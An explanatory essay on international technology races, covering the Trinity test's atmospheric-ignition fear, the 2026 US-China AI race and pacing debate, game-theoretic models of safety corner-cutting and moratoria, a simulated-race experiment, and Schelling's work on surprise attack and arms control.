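# Institutions that restrain hasty decisions in international technology races

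## Technology races, hasty decisions and the institutions that slow them

A technology race is a competition between states to be first to master a technology that would give the winner a large advantage. During the Second World War the United States built the atomic bomb because it believed Germany was building one too. It then competed with the Soviet Union over hydrogen bombs and the missiles to carry them, and both countries ran biological weapons programmes. The race that most concerns governments in 2026 is over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States is ahead (the leader) and China is behind (the laggard).

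Scholars use the word "race" loosely, though the uses described here share a fear of coming second. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* without a common definition. Several of them had in mind a competition for a still unspecified weapon that would be made possible by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. The editors also cite an article that lists five separate races between the United States and China.

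That fear can hurry a state into building, testing or deploying a technology before anyone understands it well. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that cutting corners does more damage as the systems become more capable. The fear can also hurry a state into using force. A government may attack because waiting looks worse if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon or launch the weapons it has. Deployment usually takes months or years, which leaves time for tests and reviews, while a leader who believes that missiles are on their way has only minutes to decide.

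States have tried to counter both pressures with hotlines, inspections, waiting periods, outside reviews and rules that forbid anyone to launch a weapon alone. Each has some drawback, if only delay, so it matters whether the extra time is used well.

### The fear before the Trinity test

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons, and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, and if the heat of a bomb caused enough of these collisions, their energy might cause more, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, about it. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men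 concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger.

Nobody did those experiments before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but physicists had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not rule out ignition. The United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. A year later, Teller and two colleagues argued from theory in a classified report that hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Wiescher and Langanke recount that the measurements were made only in the early 1950s, with an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. They showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

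Accounts differ on how worried the participants were. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and agreed that he had been completely certain at the time of the test. Compton seems to have been less comfortable. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after putting the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million, and that he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Bethe later said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen his calculations.

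### Acting too soon and acting too late

A hasty decision is a state's decision to build or deploy a technology, or to use force, without using time, checks or information that were available and would have been worth the wait. The definition requires that the wait be worthwhile because a state can also act too late. Acting too soon can expose it to a danger that a delay would have revealed, but it can also lose lives, benefits or the race itself by waiting when it learns nothing from the delay.

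A little algebra makes the comparison explicit. Suppose an action has a chance $p$ of doing harm of size $L$, and a delay has a chance $d$ of exposing the danger in time to avoid it. The delay is then worth $p \times d \times L$ on average. If it costs $C$, acting at once is hasty when

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

and waiting is the mistake when the inequality runs the other way. In a race the cost has two parts, $C = c + r \times W$. Here $c$ is the ordinary price of delay, such as a medicine that reaches patients late. The second part is peculiar to races: $r$ is the extra chance that the rival gets there first because of the delay, and $W$ is what the state loses if that happens. A race leaves the technology exactly as dangerous as it was. It raises the price of finding out.

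The Trinity test shows how hard it can be to weigh the danger of going ahead against the harm of delay. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so delay no longer risked a German bomb, and its main harm was a longer war with Japan. Taken at face value, Compton's reported odds gave the test a one in three million chance of killing all of the about 2.3 billion people then alive, which comes to fewer than 800 expected deaths. The war in Asia was killing more people than that within days, so waiting several years for an accelerator would seem to do more harm than good.

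But this arithmetic leaves out everyone born after 1945, and it assumes that the physicists made no mistake in a calculation about quantities nobody had measured. If the true chance of ignition, allowing for mistakes, was one in ten thousand, the expected death toll rises to 230,000. Whether the test was hasty therefore depends mostly on how much one trusts Bethe's work, and getting more people to check it would have taken almost no effort. By Bethe's own account, the work did not even reach Compton.

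The debate over AI involves the same two errors. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that failing to build the technology forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Even people who fear the race disagree about whether slower means safer. In the collection on AGI, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger because it rewards those who skip precautions.

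The weak point in Kreps's argument is that it depends on the race being open as well as fast. The editors note that competitive pressure may make states less willing to show one another what they have. If so, a fast race would bring the skipped precautions Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

Decisions about using force have the same structure, with higher stakes on both sides. A state may start a war over a false alarm if it strikes too soon, or lose the weapons it planned to retaliate with if it waits too long.

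### Deterrence, arms control and the inputs to AI

One way the nuclear powers reduced the fear of a surprise attack was by building secure second-strike forces, which can retaliate after absorbing an attack, for example from submarines that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Neither side then gains from a surprise attack, so a government that sees an ambiguous warning can wait and learn more before it responds. This is the core of what strategists mean by crisis stability.

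In his contribution to the AGI volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI could undo this. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

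Karl Mueller, in the same volume, focuses on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival is close to achieving one may attack first to prevent it. The two arguments are compatible. If both are right, a race for a technology that could never deliver a disarming strike might still cause a war.

In arms control, rival states agree to limit, ban or inspect weapons. It works best for weapons that outsiders can see and distinguish from civilian technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, need specialised plants that serve few other purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing on the AGI race, argue that AI lacks this advantage because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Inspectors checking a limit on military AI would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments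 would allow.

Frontier AI, a term that recurs in proposals about AI, means the most capable AI systems at a given time. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* uses it for "today's most powerful AI models". A frontier system may be ordinary a year later.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Some writers, including The Decoder in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, use the word only for access to advanced chips. Chips are the scarce part. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot make up for the high-end chips China lacks. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy and, if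 it chooses, its armed forces.

### The AI race at the end of 2026

The main competitors in the AI race are companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this figure and adds two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while.

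The gap in compute is wider. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio between the two countries as a whole at about nine to one. The Institute for Progress estimates that an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese firms recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

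In September 2026, some of the leader's own companies asked for a slower race. Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing, but not necessarily stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but neither government did.

President Donald Trump answered in two ways. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also dismissed the danger as "a hoax", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In the inequality above, the first answer implies that $W$ is enormous and the second that $p$ is tiny, but only the first concerns China.

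The White House did accept a milder measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump signed with six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Since 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence", the term in the accord's name, to mean AI in general. Most other writers use "superintelligence" only for AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

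Beijing says more about the danger but is no readier to slow down. China's minister of state security published an essay on six risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A foreign ministry spokesman said that China gives equal weight to development and security and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*). In early December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said more bluntly that "development is paramount." Yet Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

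Much of the Chinese objection is about who sets the terms. A country that is behind stays behind if it and the leader slow down together. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* (2026), accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge is polemical but has a basis, since Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks the United States to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which limit the chips that China can buy. The two governments did agree in September to open a dialogue on AI risks and to notify each other of incidents.

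The American argument also has a gap. It implies that some lead would be large enough to permit a slower pace, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large, nobody had a clear answer. A leading country that cannot say how large a lead is enough will always have a reason to hurry. ChinaTalk and Parrack also dispute the premise, arguing that the United States could slow down considerably and probably stay ahead.

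### Where an institution can act

An institution can intervene in a race in five ways. It can change what a state gains by being first, as a secure second-strike force does by removing the gain from a surprise attack. It can require more people to agree, so that one frightened or ambitious person cannot act alone. It can impose a fixed delay, which helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something. It can improve information about the technology or the rival through inspections, hotlines and outside reviews, though sometimes the information already exists and only has to reach the person who decides, as Bethe's calculations should have reached Compton. Finally, it can reduce what a state loses by stopping, most directly by getting the rival to stop too, or else by warning of a rival's dash early enough for a state that has paused to catch up.

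## Why competing states act before a technology is safe

The test for a hasty decision, $p \times d \times L > c + r \times W$, assumes a fixed value for $r$, the extra chance that delay lets the rival get there first. In a real race, $r$ depends on what the rival does, and the rival is making the same calculation. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, models this situation with an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Two states can end up in an equilibrium that both dislike.

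### A race between two equal states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability $x$, which stands for things like its wealth and military budget, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is

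$$k = x - s$$

The winner uses the technology. It works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, and a disaster hurts both states equally.

Research involves luck, so the better performer does not always win. State 1 wins with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

where $m$ is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time if $m = 4$ and 69% of the time if $m = 8$.

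A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely it gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity. At $\eta = 1$ a state minds its rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is therefore

$$u_1 = s_1 P_1 + (1 - \eta)\, s_2\, (1 - P_1)$$

When the states know each other's capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, but they give no general formula for it. For two equally capable states, a few lines of algebra produce one. If state 1 adds a little safety, its victories become safer, which is worth $P_1$. It also wins less often, at a rate of $m P_1 (1 - P_1)$, and each lost victory costs it $s_1 - (1-\eta)s_2$, the difference between winning and losing. It stops adding safety when the gain equals the loss:

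$$P_1 = m P_1 (1 - P_1)\,[\,s_1 - (1 - \eta) s_2\,]$$

Equal states choose the same $s$ and each wins half the time. Substituting $P_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $s_1 = s_2 = s$ gives $1 = \tfrac{m}{2}\eta s$. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{2}{m\eta}\right)$$

and the risk of disaster is $1 - s^*$.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Enmity $\eta$ | Safety $s^*$ | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
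| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |

The risk that states take here depends only on the product of decisiveness and enmity, $m\eta$. Halving either one has the same effect, and the states take no risk once the product is 2 or less. Capability does not affect the risk, so two rich states take as much risk as two poor ones.

In the top row, each state would expect a payoff of 0.50 if both chose full safety. If one state lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 69% and its payoff to 0.55, while the payoff of its rival, still at full safety, falls to 0.31. So the rival lowers its safety too, and they stop only when both have reached 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both chose full safety, and neither is any more likely to win.

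This assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the loser often runs dangerous tests too. When it does, each state's caution slows only that state but also protects its rival, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both take less care. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the same algebra gives a risk of 75% in the top row instead of 50%.

### What rivals know about each other

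Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful, and one that learns it is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners. But if two states learn they are level, both have a strong incentive to cut corners. The effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. The leader's safety is then the gap in capability divided by $\eta$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, the leader is fully safe at a gap of 0.9 and half safe at 0.45, and with no gap neither state takes any precautions.

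If each state knows only its own capability, weak states create the danger because they assume they are behind and gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated both secrecy and openness with $\eta = 0.9$ and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. Secrecy was riskier than openness when $m$ was below 6 and less risky when $m$ was above 6.

Two Cold War cases illustrate this. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States thought it was behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a real and public achievement by a close rival, and it too set off an American rush. These cases were chosen as illustrations and fit the theory only loosely, since the missile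 build-up was more about quantity than about skipping safety work.

In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. If extra effort usually becomes more decisive as a technology gets closer, openness about capabilities does the most good early in a race and may do harm near the end. In that case, confident talk about an imminent breakthrough can also make states more reckless, even when the talk is wrong.

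### Desperate laggards and safety research that backfires

A state in this model chooses once, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race that unfolds over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology, or deploy a stronger one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Knowledge grows by chance, so a state that waits may get the same performance at less risk. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

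When states can wait before deploying a technology, the danger from a laggard depends on how hostile the rivals are and how likely its crude version is to work. If enmity is high and the crude version might work, the laggard deploys it at once because it expects to lose by waiting. Catching up would lower the overall risk in this case, because the laggard could then deploy something equally powerful that it understood better. If enmity is moderate, or the crude version has little chance of working, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a footrace, in which a runner far behind gives up but one only somewhat behind may win by cutting the corner.

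This seems to contradict the finding that level rivals are the most reckless, but level rivals in this model can each hope to reach the safe version first, whereas the one-shot model has no safe version to wait for. The disagreement makes it harder to judge American export controls, which are meant to keep China behind. By Stafford and colleagues' reasoning, this policy is safest if it leaves China too far behind to compete, and most dangerous if it leaves a hostile rival just close enough to gamble. They warn against fine-tuning the gap and would rather reduce enmity, which in their model never raises the risk and often lowers it.

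Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states refrain from deploying their strongest version of the technology as long as it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they deploy it at every stage of the race. Research that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the technology is only slightly safer and the states use it much more. Further safety improvements then help, since the states are already deploying the strongest version. Bitter enemies deploy at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help between them.

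### When slowing down can hold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 that deal with slowing and stopping. The players are companies that care only about profit, though the economists think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Neither model lets a player slow down and then speed up again if its rival cheats.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed $g < 1$. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge supports, but above it there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

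Pacing means that both firms advance at speed $g$. If they race instead, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$. If the rate of disaster from racing is below $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms together, and no lasting pacing is possible. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. If the rate of disaster is above $(1-g)\alpha$, a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

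Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and what happens depends on what each firm expects. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and the effective rate of disaster is 0.9. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.400 to each of two level firms and racing is worth 0.345. A leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets only 0.340, so trying to slow down leaves it slightly worse off.

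In this pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower catches up. That would answer the Chinese complaint that a joint slowdown keeps the follower in second place, but the United States would have to give up the lead it regards as the point of the race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain here, because firms that stay within its limits can move faster and so gain less by racing. This is compatible with Stafford and colleagues' warning, which concerns research that makes a reckless deployment slightly safer rather than research that raises the speed at which everyone can safely proceed.

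Pacing also depends on detecting violations quickly. If outsiders see only the models that a firm has released, and the delay before release is $T$, the firm can race in secret for that long and gain a lead of $T(1-g)$, where $g$ is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed. With $g = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the two-month delay that ChinaTalk attributes to American companies, the lead is one month of full-speed progress. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it will still be behind.

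How much delay the firms can tolerate in observing each other depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the profit figures above and their discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09. Firms can still pace themselves when the danger is modest, but only if they can see inside each other's laboratories almost at once. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the companies for this reason.

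### Waiting for the other side to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can never start again once they stop. They assume that the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

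This reasoning fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, this delay harms the first firm so much that racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually. If detection is faster but still imperfect, both firms do stop, but each would rather stop second. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. It is short if detection is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only the progress it can make before it learns that its rival has stopped.

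Mistrust does more damage than delays in learning that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, which can be read as a year. If both firms are sure that the other is rational, endless racing can sustain itself only if each firm takes more than 15 years to learn that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

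At middling levels of trust, an institution that only partly improves monitoring could undo an agreement that worked without the improvement. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can still stop together on an agreed date as long as news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other. If news arrives somewhat faster, the agreement collapses because each firm prefers to keep racing past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped. Monitoring helps again only when news takes less than about seven months, which is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

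### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

In the model of two equal states, a state with $\eta = 1$ is indifferent between its rival's victory and a catastrophe, which seems an odd way to think about human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how costly a catastrophe must be before a state would rather hold back. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control of it if they win, or to pause and accept no risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss $1 - W$, and a loss of control $-H$, where $H$ can be as large as one likes. (They write $C$ for this cost.)

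The chance of winning has the same form as before. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and decisiveness is 10, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for $H$. Both states race when $H$ is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when $H$ is above about 8.9. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. Reducing the winner's advantage $W$ to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Unequal states can also end up in what they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing to overtake it.

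This stays close to the earlier model. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, enmity equals $W/(1+H)$. A worse disaster therefore has the same effect as lower enmity, because the effect depends on how bad losing is compared with disaster.

The low threshold of 1.6 for $H$ also depends on states facing an all-or-nothing choice. With decisiveness at 10, the formula for two equal states gives full safety only when $\eta$ is 0.2 or less, which requires $H$ to be at least 4. The difference arises because Roussel and colleagues allow a state to break the moratorium only by taking on the whole 15% risk. A state that could cheat slightly would be tempted sooner, so a moratorium strong enough to deter open racing might still fail to prevent small violations.

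Whether governments wait until a technology is safe depends on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. It shows that people are worried, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing to its rival. Trump has called the danger a hoax, which is evidence against the paper's claim.

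### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people cut corners in the way these models predict. They recruited participants online through Prolific and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

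A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Over nine rounds at the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7. Participants still often chose Unsafe.

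Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The data supported neither of their two main preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. However, participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others.

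The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was imitation. In one regression, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In a fuller regression, a rival's Unsafe choice made the odds about 1.8 times as high for a participant who had just played Safe. But this could be partly because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In a regression that allows for such differences, the effect is much smaller and just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.057$).

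The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices ($p = 0.113$). For a participant who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of a larger lead was a slight increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

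In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike in the races that matter most. The results give some reason to think that one side's recklessness encourages the other's, and that making an accident worse for whoever causes it may reduce risk-taking less than one would hope. They cannot show how much decisiveness or enmity there is between two governments.

### What an institution can change, and what the models leave out

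Reducing enmity is the most promising approach, since it never makes things worse in any of the models that include enmity. Rivals could reduce it by promising the loser a share of the benefits or by ensuring that the loser stays safe from attack. Secure nuclear forces, for example, make finishing second less dangerous, even though they do not change who finishes first. Decisiveness is harder to change because it depends largely on the technology, but governments can at least avoid exaggerating it.

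Inspectors and embedded evaluators can shorten the time it takes to discover cheating. The models support this more strongly when rivals are pacing themselves and can speed up again if another cheats than when they are stopping for good and do not trust each other. Independent reviewers can change a government's estimate of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Funding safety research helps most when it lets everyone safely advance faster.

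These conclusions rest on large simplifications. The main versions of all these models have only two players, who know how decisive the race is and how much their rival minds losing. Neither player can attack the other's laboratories or misread a warning. The examples use illustrative values, so their results show the direction of an effect but are a poor guide to its real size.

The most important simplification is that each state decides as one actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model, noting that an American president's party also has to win the next election, which may reward a short-term lead over long-term safety. In the AI race, the heads of leading American companies want a slower pace but their government does not, so the people who choose $s$ are not the people who worry most about $W$. A state also has no single estimate of the danger. Bethe and Compton,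 for example, seem to have had different estimates before the Trinity test.

Each player in these models is a single decision-maker with nobody to consult, so the models cannot show whether requiring a second person's consent helps. They also cannot represent a leader who panics, because every player except the fanatics in *Racing to Ruin* weighs the risks correctly. The models explain why a calm and well-informed government might still act too soon, but a frightened or badly informed one could do so even without a rival close behind.

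## How mutual destruction changes the reward for waiting

The race models leave out the possibility that one state attacks the other, which was the main worry of American nuclear strategists in the 1950s. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rivals who both wanted peace could still go to war because each feared the other.

He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot sooner. Two countries with bombers parked on open airfields are in the same position if whoever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers.

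### How likely an attack must be before a state strikes first

Suppose that striking first costs a state $F$, because the victim retaliates with whatever survives, and that absorbing a first strike costs $S$. Peace costs nothing. If the state puts the chance of an imminent attack at $q$, waiting costs $q \times S$ on average, while striking costs $F$ for certain. It does better to strike when

$$q > \frac{F}{S}$$

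Let $S = 100$. If a surprise attack would destroy most of the rival's weapons, $F$ might be 60, and the state strikes once it thinks the chance that the rival will attack is above 0.60. If most of the weapons would survive and the rival would retaliate with them, $F$ might be 95, and the threshold rises to 0.95. When $F$ reaches 100, striking first isn't worthwhile even if the state is certain that the rival will attack.

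A leader with the higher threshold is more likely to check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose that during a crisis a leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at 5%, and then a radar reports incoming missiles. The radar detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, so the alarm raises the chance of attack to about 70%. A leader with a threshold of 0.60 launches, while one with a threshold of 0.95 waits for a second, independent sensor. If that sensor is equally accurate and detects nothing, the chance falls to about 20%.

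In this example, the leader can wait because the rival's weapons are safe. The leader also benefits from having secure weapons, since a state that can still retaliate loses less by waiting. Schelling compared an insecure balance to a gunfight in a Western, in which either man can kill the other but only the one who shoots first survives. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first, and the standoff would have crisis stability.

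### When fear feeds on itself

In Schelling's first model, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is below 0.5 for both, both hold back, and their fears add nothing to the original danger. If it is above 0.5 for either, both attack at once. Schelling had expected the fears to compound instead, with each side's worry adding to the other's.

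He did find a spiral when he added an imperfect warning system. Each side decides how much evidence it needs before it treats a radar signal as an attack. If it requires less evidence, it will miss fewer bombers but mistake more seagulls for bombers. A side that grows more worried lowers its standard, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other side a reason to lower its own. These adjustments may level off or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

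Even if both sides settle into stable policies, they end up too quick to act on warnings, because each ignores the danger that its own false alarms create for the other. Schelling showed that if the two sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical warning systems, they would be safest with none. This result fails if a side values a successful surprise attack more than peace, because it then holds back only for fear of detection.

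Rivals would struggle to enforce an agreement to react less hastily to alarms, because each can photograph the other's radars but cannot see the instructions that tell officers how long to wait before they are sure. Schelling therefore suggested changing the equipment. Both sides could build forces poorly suited to surprise attack, and the richer side might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

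### Arms control between enemies

These ideas gave arms control a new purpose. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that enemies share an interest in removing the advantage of striking first, even if they don't trust each other. He and Morton Halperin developed the case in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They treated arms control as part of military policy, so a measure could be worthwhile even if it saved no money and removed no weapons.

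Cutting weapons can make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 200 missiles, and each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the other side's. An attacker who fires everything leaves the other side about 100 missiles to retaliate with. If both sides had first cut their forces to 20, only about 10 would survive. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how the United States and the Soviet Union would fare by striking first or by waiting, given their forces at the time. They found no undue instability, but warned that cuts might create some unless the two countries also based their remaining weapons more safely.

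Schelling saw that judging each measure by its effect on surprise attack is difficult in practice, because the effect depends on technical details that change. A satellite that gives warning of an attack one year may help an attacker find targets the next, so negotiators can finish an agreement just as the reason for it disappears.

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, thought most people were too confident that nuclear weapons had already made war irrational. "Deterrence, however, is not automatic," Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A journalist had suggested that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers had separate bases and very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving an attack by that many missiles would be about one in a million.

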